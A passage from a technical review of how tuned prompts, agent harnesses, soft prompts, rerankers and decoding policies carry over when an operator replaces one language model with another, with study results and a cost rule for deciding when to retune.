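Lin and colleagues tested the new models on the same 89 tasks they had used to evolve the harness, so it is unclear whether the gain reflects general usefulness. If the harness had picked up facts about those tasks, such as what the graders check for, it would help almost any model on them but would not help an operator whose agent does other work. Counting correct answers doesn't remove this problem, because the count covers only those tasks.

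To separate the two kinds of overfitting, researchers need to change the model and the tasks independently. Zhang and colleagues did so with HarnessCompass. They evolved it on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. These are the gains over the starting harness, in percentage points:

| | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (source) | 12.0 | 8.8 |
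| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.4 |

The table shows the effect of changing the model down each column and of changing the tasks across each row. Both changes reduced the gain, by roughly similar amounts. The exact sizes are uncertain because Sonnet's 8-point gain on the evolution tasks amounts to only four tasks. Still, a test on those tasks alone would have made the harness look more than twice as useful to Sonnet as it was on new tasks.

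AHE's harness seems to be tuned more to its tasks than to its model. When Lin and colleagues moved it to SWE-bench Verified and kept GPT-5.4, the gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, or two tasks out of 500, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens. When Zhang and colleagues ran AHE on their own 50 tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points on those tasks and by 3.1 on the remaining 450. The average gain of 7.2 points for models from other developers is therefore good evidence that the harness did not depend on GPT-5.4, but it gives little reason to expect the harness to help those models on other tasks.

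The ten harnesses in the VERSE study also lost much more when the task changed than when the model did. When Wang and colleagues kept the small source model but moved the harnesses from software repair to Terminal-Bench, all ten scored below the untuned harness, by an average of 5.1 points. They also cite another team's 2026 re-evaluation of harness evolution, which found that gains can come from overfitting to patterns in particular tasks rather than from better design. Many earlier studies had reported a harness's results on the same benchmark they used to search for it.

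Xia and colleagues studied where the losses come from when the tasks change. They evolved harnesses for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 100 software tasks, then tested them with the same model on a different benchmark, DeepSWE. Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent rewrites the harness after reading earlier scores and records, lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 69.0%. The team's own method, TransHarness, raised it to 76.4%. The two methods repaired almost the same number of failures, worth 12.7 and 13.0 points respectively, but Meta-Harness spoiled successes worth 16.8 points and TransHarness only 9.7. Meta-Harness spoiled 23% of the model's successes, and given how many failures it repaired, anything above about 17% would produce a net loss.

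TransHarness limits the damage by making its additions conditional. Each one pairs a trigger, such as the agent being about to finish, with advice to check something in the current task. The method rejects triggers that fire in nearly every run and those that fire more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A reviewing model also removes advice that goes too far. For example, a draft instruction to run the existing tests and fix any failures was revised to cover only failures that the agent's own changes had caused. Conditional additions might also do less harm to a new model, since a guard against repetition has no effect if it never fires. Xia and colleagues did not test this, because they evolved a separate harness for each model.

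HarnessCompass uses a stricter rule against fitting the tasks. It rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair, and judges each edit by whether it would still help with a software library the agent has never seen. With this rule alone, GPT-5.4 gained 8.0 points on the evolution tasks and 6.8 on new ones, a much smaller drop than AHE's.

These studies have no comparable rule for screening out edits that suit only the source model. Such a rule would be harder to write, because an instruction to stop repeating commands doesn't name a model and looks like good advice for any of them. To catch such edits, the optimizer would have to run each one on a second model before keeping it. The exact-block editing tool might well pass that test, but the 15-command deadline might not.

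## Does text transfer better than embeddings and weights?

The evidence only partly supports keeping tuning in text when an operator expects to change models. A new model can at least read instructions written for an old one, even if they suit it badly, but it may be unable to use tuning stored as numbers, either in the old model's weights or in vectors that model took as input. However, some vectors carry over almost perfectly after translation, and text can bring the old model's habits with it.

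### Vectors made for one model

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding before processing it. A *soft prompt* is a set of extra vectors that engineers feed to the model in place of word embeddings. They train these vectors to improve the model's outputs, without changing its weights. The trained vectors don't have to match any word.

*Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies services that keep a soft prompt for each user so that one model can make personal recommendations to all of them. These prompts fail on a new model for two reasons. The new model's embeddings may have a different length, so a vector of 2,048 numbers won't fit a model that uses 3,072. Even if the lengths match, training gives the numbers a different meaning in each model, so a vector that leads the old model to predict high ratings for horror films could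 be noise to the new one. A written note that the user likes horror films avoids both problems because each model converts the words into its own embeddings.

### Notes and training samples from another model

*Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) compared text with fine-tuning in agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. An agent attempted practice tasks many times, and a program extracted reusable items from records of these attempts. The transfer test used procedures, short sequences of steps that recur in one kind of task. For example, one procedure gives the tap the agent usually makes after opening a weather app's city list and choosing a city.

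The model that recorded the experience is the *producer*. The researchers passed its procedures to a consumer in two forms. In one, a program added up to five procedures to the prompt as notes at each step, favouring those recorded on a screen like the current one. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the consumer on samples made from the procedures, so that it learned to predict the next action. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on new tasks, in percentage points:

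| Producer | Notes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (itself) | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +4.8 | −1.4 |
| GUI-Owl-8B (another family) | +3.6 | −7.5 |

Notes from the 4B model gave 61% of the gain that the model using them got from its own notes. Notes from GUI-Owl gave 100%, and notes from the 32B model gave 133%. Fine-tuning on another model's samples lowered the success rate every time. The pattern was the same in an upgrade from the 8B model to the 32B model: the 8B model's notes raised the 32B model's success rate by 3.2 points, while fine-tuning on the 8B model's samples lowered it by 1.4 points.

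This experiment transferred training samples, not trained weights. The samples consisted of screenshots, text and actions, which every agent could process, but the gain still did not carry over. The difference was in how the receiving agent used the experience. An agent can ignore a note, and notes about procedures changed an agent's next action in only 33% of the steps that Wu and colleagues checked. Fine-tuning changes how the agent acts on every screen, including those where it was already doing well.

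Procedures are also the kind of experience best suited to notes when the model isn't swapped. In the main experiments, where agents reused their own experience, procedures raised success by 5.2 points when saved as notes and by 1.0 when used for fine-tuning. Locators, which record where a named button sits on a screen, added 1.8 points as notes and 6.7 through fine-tuning. Samples of locators might transfer much better than samples of procedures, because a button's position is a fact about the app, but the producer tests did not include locators.

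The notes also depended on the code that selected them. When the program chose notes by the task's wording and ignored the current screen, procedures lost 3.9 points of their 5.2-point gain. An operator who kept the text but not the selection method would lose most of the benefit.

### Information gaps and policy gaps

To explain when experience transfers, Wu and colleagues measured two differences between each producer and consumer. The *information gap* is the share of a group of tasks that the producer solves and the consumer does not. If a group has ten alarm-clock tasks and the producer solves three that the consumer fails, the gap is 0.3. The *policy gap* is how often the consumer would act differently from the producer on the same screen. If the consumer would act differently on 46 of 100 shared screens, such as by scrolling through a list where the producer opens the search box, the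 gap is 0.46.

The researchers then compared 15 producer–consumer pairs on 16 groups of tasks, with three runs of each. They sorted the results by each gap and divided them into sixths:

| | Lowest sixth | Highest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from notes, by information gap | +0.2 | +11.3 |
| Gain from fine-tuning, by policy gap | +4.0 | −5.7 |

Notes therefore helped when they contained something the consumer did not know. The producer's overall ability hardly mattered once the researchers held the information gap fixed (rank correlation 0.05), so a weaker model's notes can help with the tasks it does better. Fine-tuning also benefited from new information, but lost more as the two models' usual actions diverged.

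Models from different families tend to have larger policy gaps, so some other difference between the families could have caused the losses. One experiment helps rule this out. The researchers retrained GUI-Owl on Qwen3-VL-8B's successful runs, which lowered the policy gap from 0.46 to 0.17 and left the information gap at 0.07. Qwen then lost 2.0 points instead of 7.5 when fine-tuned on the retrained model's samples.

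The policy gap doesn't explain the remaining loss. The 4B, 8B and 32B Qwen models all had a gap of 0.16 with the 8B consumer, yet only the 8B model's own samples helped it. (A model's choices can differ from its own records, presumably because the practice runs included some random choices.) Wu and colleagues attribute most of the gain from a model's own samples to practice. Fine-tuning the 8B model only on its own successful runs added 0.6 points, close to the 0.9 from its full set of procedures. That would explain why the samples lose their value even when the new model is closely related to the old one, since the new model needs practice on its own way of doing the task.

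### Translating soft prompts

Some tuned vectors can still move if engineers train a translator for them. Zhao and colleagues use an adapter, a small neural network that takes a user's old soft prompt and outputs one for the new model. If p is the old prompt, Φ the adapter and M the new model, training adjusts only Φ to reduce

Σ L(M(Φ(p), item), y)

where y is the user's actual rating of the item and L measures the error in the prediction. The adapter therefore learns from the new model's results, and it never needs to reproduce what the old model did with the prompt.

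They moved prompts from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. For Amazon and Yelp ratings of one to five stars, the table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. For clicks on news articles, it gives the probability that the model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Soft prompts on the new model | Amazon | Yelp | News |
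|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.235 | 1.667 | 0.492 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.941 | 1.199 | 0.578 |
| Translated | 0.914 | 1.107 | 0.655 |

The translated prompts did better than new ones trained on the target model, so retention was above 100% on all three tests. A translation adapter trained on 2,000 of the 30,287 Amazon users reached an error of 0.932 after about half an hour of computing, while full retraining took 24 hours.

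It is less clear how much of this gain came from the old prompts. All users share the adapter, so it can learn how to predict ratings in general, which would help even a user whose old prompt contained nothing useful. Retraining fits each user's vector only to that user's records, about 39 per person on Amazon, so it can't pool data this way. Training the same adapter on prompts shuffled between users would show how much personal information had survived.

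There is some evidence that the old prompts mattered. Translating a user's prompts from both Llama and StableLM into a single prompt for Phi-3 gave an error of 0.922, compared with 0.929 from Llama's alone and 0.938 from StableLM's alone. Moving the prompts through a chain of five models did not raise the error, which was 0.935 at the start and 0.928 at the end, although each move needed a new adapter and user data to train it.

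### A DNA signal passed between language models

A simpler translation works if both models can represent the same things. Fatehi (2026), in *Inter-Model Semantic Hub*, connected Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, to four language models without training any of them. Evo 2 turns a gene's DNA into a vector x. The language model, or host, processes the gene's symbol, protein name and description, and the average of its internal vectors at one layer gives a target t. With both centred on their averages, ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

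Σ ‖t − xW‖² + λ‖W‖²

over 8,319 genes. The second term keeps the entries of W small, so that the map doesn't fit noise. For a new gene, Fatehi wrote the map's output into the host at placeholder positions in the prompt and asked five-option questions, such as which biological pathway the gene belongs to. Qwen3.5-4B answered 41.8% correctly with the real DNA and 19.6% with a shuffled copy, a gain of 22.2 points.

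To reuse a map made for one host in another, Fatehi fitted a second ridge map between the two hosts' internal vectors for the same gene texts. This step used no DNA and none of the test questions. These are the gains for all 16 combinations:

| Map made for | Used by Qwen3.5-4B | Used by Qwen3.6-27B | Used by Mistral-7B | Used by OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.2 | 26.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
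| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.3 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | 26.1 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21.9 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

Retention is between 97% and 103%, and the average own-tuning advantage rounds to 0.0. Between two language models, even a rotation with a single change of scale did as well as the ridge map once the vectors had the right length, but a rotation from Evo 2 to a language model kept only 39–65% of the gain. Language models from different developers therefore seem to arrange descriptions of genes in much the same way, which favours the shared-usefulness view.

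The translation depends on having pairs of representations of the same item, one from each model. Gene descriptions provide these pairs because both models can process the text. A user's soft prompt has no counterpart in the new model, so Zhao and colleagues had to train their adapter on prediction errors. The vector must also enter the host model at a suitable depth. In Mistral-7B, the gain was about 20 points at the best layers, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way through the model, and disappeared a few layers later.

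This near-perfect transfer is weak evidence about components that engineers have optimized on a model's behaviour. Fatehi fitted each map to the host's vectors for gene texts and never adjusted it to improve the host's answers, so the map had little chance to fit the host's particular behaviour. The signal mainly identifies the gene, and the host answers from its existing knowledge. Substituting another gene's DNA removed the gain.

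The same experiments show that text is not always better. When Fatehi pasted the DNA into the prompt as letters, all four hosts scored at chance. With the gene's symbol in the prompt, they scored between 41% and 59%, slightly to clearly better than with the translated vector. Text worked best when it put the information in terms the host could already interpret, which here required identifying the gene first.

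### Decoding policies moved from LLaDA to Dream

A component made of numbers may need no translation if its inputs mean the same thing for both models. In *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to control models that write by filling in blanks, several at a time and in any order. At each step, the language model makes a guess for every blank and gives each guess a confidence between 0 and 1. The network, called an unmasking policy, decides which guesses to keep. Its inputs are the confidences, the positions still blank and the step number. It uses no embeddings, so a policy trained on one such model, LLaDA, can run unchanged on another, Dream.

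The researchers trained the policies by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = r(1 − n/T)^α

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of steps used and T is the maximum. The constant α sets how steeply the reward falls with each extra step. With a maximum of 256 steps, a correct answer after 64 steps earns 0.75 if α is 1, but only 0.06 if α is 10.

Four of the five policies trained on LLaDA with α between 0 and 10 did about as well on Dream as policies trained on Dream. The exception, which had the steepest reward, answered about 38% of school maths problems correctly in roughly ten steps on LLaDA, compared with 18% for Fast-dLLM, a simple rule that keeps every guess above a fixed confidence. The policy lost that lead on Dream. Jazbec and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to patterns in LLaDA's confidences.

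This fits the idea that harder optimization makes a component less portable, but the evidence is one policy moved between one pair of models, and training with this reward was unstable. A higher α also changes the training goal rather than the amount of training, since all five policies trained once on the same roughly 15,000 examples. A policy that finishes in ten steps must accept many guesses at once, so small differences between the models' confidences may matter more, regardless of how hard the policy was optimized.

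The other four policies also had a smaller advantage to lose. On LLaDA, they had roughly matched Fast-dLLM, a rule that needs no training, so their success on Dream doesn't show that an advantage over Fast-dLLM can transfer. A better test would be to save copies of one policy throughout training and try each on both models. If later copies did better on LLaDA but worse on Dream, the extra training would be the likely cause.

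### Work histories and inherited habits

A new model may also inherit text that nobody wrote as instructions. When an agent changes models partway through a long job, the new model usually receives a record of the old one's work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this on shopping, travel planning and web research, with later tasks that depended on earlier ones. They measured habits such as the length of search queries and calculated how far each moved towards the old model's:

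shift = (inherited − own) / (old − own)

Suppose the new model writes four-word queries when it continues from its own history, and the old model writes eight-word queries. If the new model writes seven-word queries when it continues from the old model's history, the shift is 0.75.

In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model's shopping score rose by about 35 points when it inherited the larger model's history. Inherited mistakes do not fully explain these effects, because the pattern persisted, with smaller changes in score, when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures.

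These results are compatible with the phone study, where notes from a weaker model helped, because the two studies used different baselines. Choi and colleagues compared an inherited history with the model's own, while the phone study compared notes with no notes. In the phone study, Qwen3-VL-8B also did worse with the weaker model's notes than with its own, gaining 2.2 points instead of 3.6.

Summarizing the history reduced the carry-over of habits, but whether this helped depended on which model took over. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the 4B model, its average score was 23.7 with the full history and 29.9 with a summary. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, a summary lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7, perhaps because it removed useful details and good examples. Choi and colleagues therefore tested a method that summarizes only the weaker model's work, and only when the stronger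 model takes over. When the models changed repeatedly, this method scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 comparisons, but the operator has to know which model is stronger at the task.

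## When is retuning for the new model worth the cost?

An operator who replaces a model can keep the tuned component or retune it for the new model, unless they tuned it on several models from the start. Keeping it makes sense if most of what it learned helps any model, and retuning makes sense if the new model needs something different. With some components, the operator has little choice. A soft prompt can't work on a new model without an adapter like the one Zhao and colleagues trained, and a reward model used with PPO may need rebuilding if its lineage doesn't match the new policy's. For prompts, rerankers and harnesses, the choice depends on costs as well as on how well the component transfers.

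### Choosing a replacement

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint is forced to change models about every 12 months. The engineers started with models that had passed the company's checks on cost, privacy and licensing, and dropped any that couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needs. They compared the rest with Haiku, using the old prompt, and dropped any that were slower, refused too often or were not clearly more accurate. They then checked the style of the remaining models' answers and picked a combination of models that covered every region.

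Claude 4 Sonnet graded the answers, and the engineers graded a sample to correct for its mistakes. On the company's own questions, it passed about 91% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, only 71% of the answers it passes are correct. The correction assumes that Claude 4 Sonnet makes mistakes at the same rate for every candidate model. The rate may differ for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the largest gain in accuracy, because AI judges tend to favour related models.

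Testing a candidate model with the old prompt can underrate it, because errors caused by the prompt look like weaknesses of the model. Qwen3-32B failed the format check until the engineers added examples of correct output to its prompt. It then beat Haiku's accuracy by 6 to 10 points and became the main replacement, at a lower price. The engineers eliminated two GPT-OSS models for failing the same check, and they don't report trying added examples with either one.

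Testing candidate models with the old prompt can also rank them in the wrong order. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on five sets of programming problems. With a prompt from GPT-4o, o4-mini scored 65.1% and o3 scored 63.5%. With the best optimizer's prompts for each model, o3 scored 69.8% and o4-mini 69.2%. The second gap is small, and the optimizers tuned on some of the test questions, but o4-mini no longer led. Retuning for every candidate would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to fix simple format failures for all of them and retune only for the finalists.

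Verint's engineers tried retuning their prompt for one finalist, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Putting key instructions in capitals raised estimated accuracy by 2.6 points on the company's questions and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both 90% intervals include zero. An automatic optimizer, MIPROv2, added 8.0 points on the company's questions and nothing on HotpotQA, and made the model decline to answer more often. The engineers concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well.

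### Revising the old prompt

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report a worse result for old prompts in *Prompt Migration*. Their company, Tursio, sells a search program that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and any failure blocked a release. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. For example, when asked about a trend "over time", it left out the sorting by date, which GPT-4 had inferred without an instruction in the prompt.

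To prepare for later migrations, the team built a testbed of 110 questions based on customers' queries, including rewordings and questions that had failed before. They run it on the new model, rewrite the prompts that caused failures using the provider's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the product's ordinary tests and add any new problems to the testbed. The first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks, though the team's experience probably helped too. OpenAI gave a year's notice for GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview, so a two-month migration would have taken up most of the notice period for GPT-4.5-preview.

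The team revised the prompts until they passed all the tests on GPT-4.1, so the result shows that the prompts can be repaired but not how well they would work on new questions. The prompts also grew from a few lines to a page, which raises the cost of every request.

Automatic retuning can damage an old prompt if the optimizer uses only errors, since a rewrite that fixes one mistake may delete an instruction that was preventing others. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAS, a method designed to prevent this. TRAS runs the old prompt on the new model and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A language model reads the wrong answers and suggests changes, then reads the right answers and lists the instructions that seem to have produced them. TRAS collects two versions of the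 suggestions and two of the list, merges each pair, and rewrites the prompt to make the changes while keeping the listed instructions.

The researchers moved prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and compared TRAS with PromptAgent, which learns only from errors. These are GPT-4o's scores, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Untuned prompt | Old prompt | PromptAgent from untuned | PromptAgent from old | TRAS from old |
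|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 71.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 54.8 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 84.5 |
| Table reading | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 69.9 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Entailment | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 87.5 |

Retuning the old prompt with PromptAgent made it worse on three of the five tasks, while retuning it with TRAS improved it on all five. But PromptAgent usually did better when it started from the untuned prompt, so the old prompt may not have been a good starting point. Davari and colleagues did not run TRAS from the untuned prompt on GPT-4o, so their results don't show how much the old prompt contributed.

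The table also shows how much the best choice depends on the task. The old prompt did slightly better than a new one from PromptAgent on causal judgement, table reading and entailment. On geometric shapes, the old prompt kept only 14% of the gain, close to the 17% that GRACE's prompt kept on the same kind of task.

### A rule for deciding

Retuning pays if

a × v × T > C

where a is the own-tuning advantage in points, v is the value of one point per month, T is the number of months the new model will stay in use, and C is the cost of tuning and testing. Here are two systems with invented numbers, in which each extra correct answer is worth 50 cents:

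| | Busy system | Rarely used system |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of a point per month (v) | $5,000 | $10 |
| Own-tuning advantage (a) | 1 point | 1 point |
| Life of the model (T) | 12 months | 12 months |
| Benefit of retuning | $60,000 | $120 |
| Cost (C) | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The operator should retune only the busy system. If the provider withdrew the model after three months, the benefit of retuning that system would fall to $15,000 and would no longer cover the cost.

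Nobody knows the own-tuning advantage before tuning. It was 1.9 to 3.5 points for the image prompts that Liu and colleagues moved to Qwen3.5-4B, and over 13 points for GRACE's prompts on GPT-4.1. But an operator can calculate the advantage needed to break even, C/(vT). For the rarely used system, this is 167 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the operator can rule out retuning without measuring anything.

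For the busy system, the break-even advantage is a third of a percentage point, which is hard to detect. In the ANLI experiment by Chlenski and colleagues, prompts tuned on another model changed about 10% of answers. At that rate, a test might need around 36,000 questions for a gain of a third of a point to be two standard errors above zero. Verint found no clear gain, but its test was far smaller and could have missed one worth having. At 5.3 million chats a month, a one-point gain could mean about 53,000 more correct answers.

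*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Amazon, where models extract product details such as colour and size. Its method keeps the task's rules word for word and searches for better formatting and output instructions. For five models reading text alone, the adapted prompts raised F1 by 0.5 to 1.5 points over the old prompt. Adapting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model, and the automated method took two. The hand-adapted and automated prompts scored about the same, so the time saved matters more to the decision than any difference in quality. On Nova Premier, the experts' text prompt scored 77.4%, compared with 77.5% for the old prompt.

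Their results also show that the rule needs another term. A retuned prompt may cost more to run, so the extra monthly running cost, e, has to come off the benefit:

(a × v − e) × T > C

On Nova Lite, the adapted prompt raised F1 by 1.45 points and added 0.007 cents per request. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised F1 by 0.56 points but increased the cost of a request from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. If we treat a point of F1 as a point of accuracy, each extra correct answer cost about half a cent on Nova Lite and $20 on Claude. The adapted prompt loses money unless a correct answer is worth more than that, and the loss grows with the number of requests.

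Most of the cost of tuning a harness comes from running the agent. Lbath and colleagues needed between 190 and 525 training episodes for their two Gemma models, plus more runs to test each proposed change.

### Learning how two models' prompts differ

A company with many prompts might be able to learn once how to convert them from one model to another. In PromptBridge, Wang and colleagues first tuned two prompts for each of 54 programming tasks, one for the old model and one for the new. GPT-5 then compared the pairs and summarized how the new model's prompts differed. It used this summary to rewrite old prompts for other tasks, without any test results from those tasks.

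These are average scores on five sets of programming problems, with GPT-4o as the source model:

| Target model | Old prompt | GPT-5 rewrite without the summary | PromptBridge | Best prompts tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |

On o3, PromptBridge achieved 87% of the improvement from tuning on that model, and on o4-mini it did better than tuning. The summary seems to matter, since GPT-5 did worse when given only the name of the new model. However, Wang and colleagues say the GPT-4o prompt can also be viewed as a default prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore be what any tuning would add, rather than the result of fixing a mismatch between models.

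The method was less reliable in a system of four cooperating agents. When Llama replaced GPT-4o in the planning agent alone, the system solved 92.1% of problems with the old prompt and 87.2% with the converted one. When Llama replaced GPT-4o in all four agents, the system scored almost the same with either kind of prompt.

Learning the conversion takes 108 tuning runs, one on the old model and one on the new model for each of the 54 tasks. If the runs cost about the same, an operator with fewer than 108 prompts would spend less by tuning each one directly. Conversion becomes less expensive if the operator has kept the old model's tuned prompts from the previous migration, or if someone else publishes the summary. It can also help when the operator has no test questions for a prompt.

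### Tuning on several models at once

The remaining option is to tune a component on several models before any swap. There is little controlled evidence for this, and the two most relevant experiments used models that are now old and small.

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Towards a Search Engine for Machines*, trained rerankers for three readers: T5, BART, and a version of T5 that encodes each document separately (FiD). Each reader answered from one document at a time, and the reranker learned to favour documents that led to correct answers. They compared rerankers tuned on a single reader with ones tuned on all three. The table averages five sets of questions:

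| Reader | Reranker tuned on this reader | Reranker tuned on all three |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| BART | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| FiD | 56.3 | 56.7 |

(It leaves out a sixth set, on which the shared reranker's scores match those without any reranker to two decimal places, which suggests an error.)

With the shared reranker, no reader's average score fell, and the largest drop on any one question set was 0.7 points. But the shared reranker was also trained on three times as much feedback, which could explain its small advantage. A test with all 18 combinations of reader and question set gives better evidence that the readers needed much the same documents. When the same reranker was trained on feedback from all of them, specifying the reader and task raised its average score by only 0.04 points.

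Rerankers trained on several readers also helped three models that were not used in training (PEGASUS, Mistral and Llama 2). On Natural Questions, the shared reranker raised Mistral's score from 15.2% to 21.4%. The baseline was a simple keyword search, though, and Salemi and Zamani did not test a single-reader reranker on these models, so the result doesn't show that tuning on several readers made the reranker more portable.

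Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, did make that comparison. They tuned five-token prompts that get a model to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. Normally one model both proposes candidate prompts and selects the best. In the mixed version, BERT-base proposed them and T5-large selected. The table gives the percentage of facts completed correctly, with retention calculated from the averages:

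| Prompts | BERT-base | T5-large | 13 other models | Retention on the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 34.8 | 28.2 | 20.5 | – |
| Tuned on BERT-base | 50.1 | 32.3 | 24.7 | 40% |
| Tuned on T5-large | 20.8 | 42.0 | 16.9 | −35% |
| Tuned on both | 41.1 | 44.5 | 27.4 | 67% |

Tuning prompts with both BERT-base and T5-large made them much more portable, but BERT-base scored 9.0 points lower than with its own prompts, while T5-large scored 2.5 points higher. Of the 13 other models, only BERT-base's two close relatives did worse with the mixed prompts than with BERT-base's own prompts. Another pair was less successful. When T5-large proposed prompts and GPT-2 Medium selected them, the average over all 15 models was 16.0%, below the 18.9% for prompts tuned on either model alone.

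The decision rule applies here too, because a shared component that avoids retuning later may perform worse now. For the busy system above, a loss of 0.7 points would cost $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year, which is more than the $20,000 needed to retune. A loss of 9 points would cost $45,000 a month. Without tests on current models, an operator can't assume the loss will be small. It would be safer to tune one component on the current model and another on several, then compare them on the current model before choosing.
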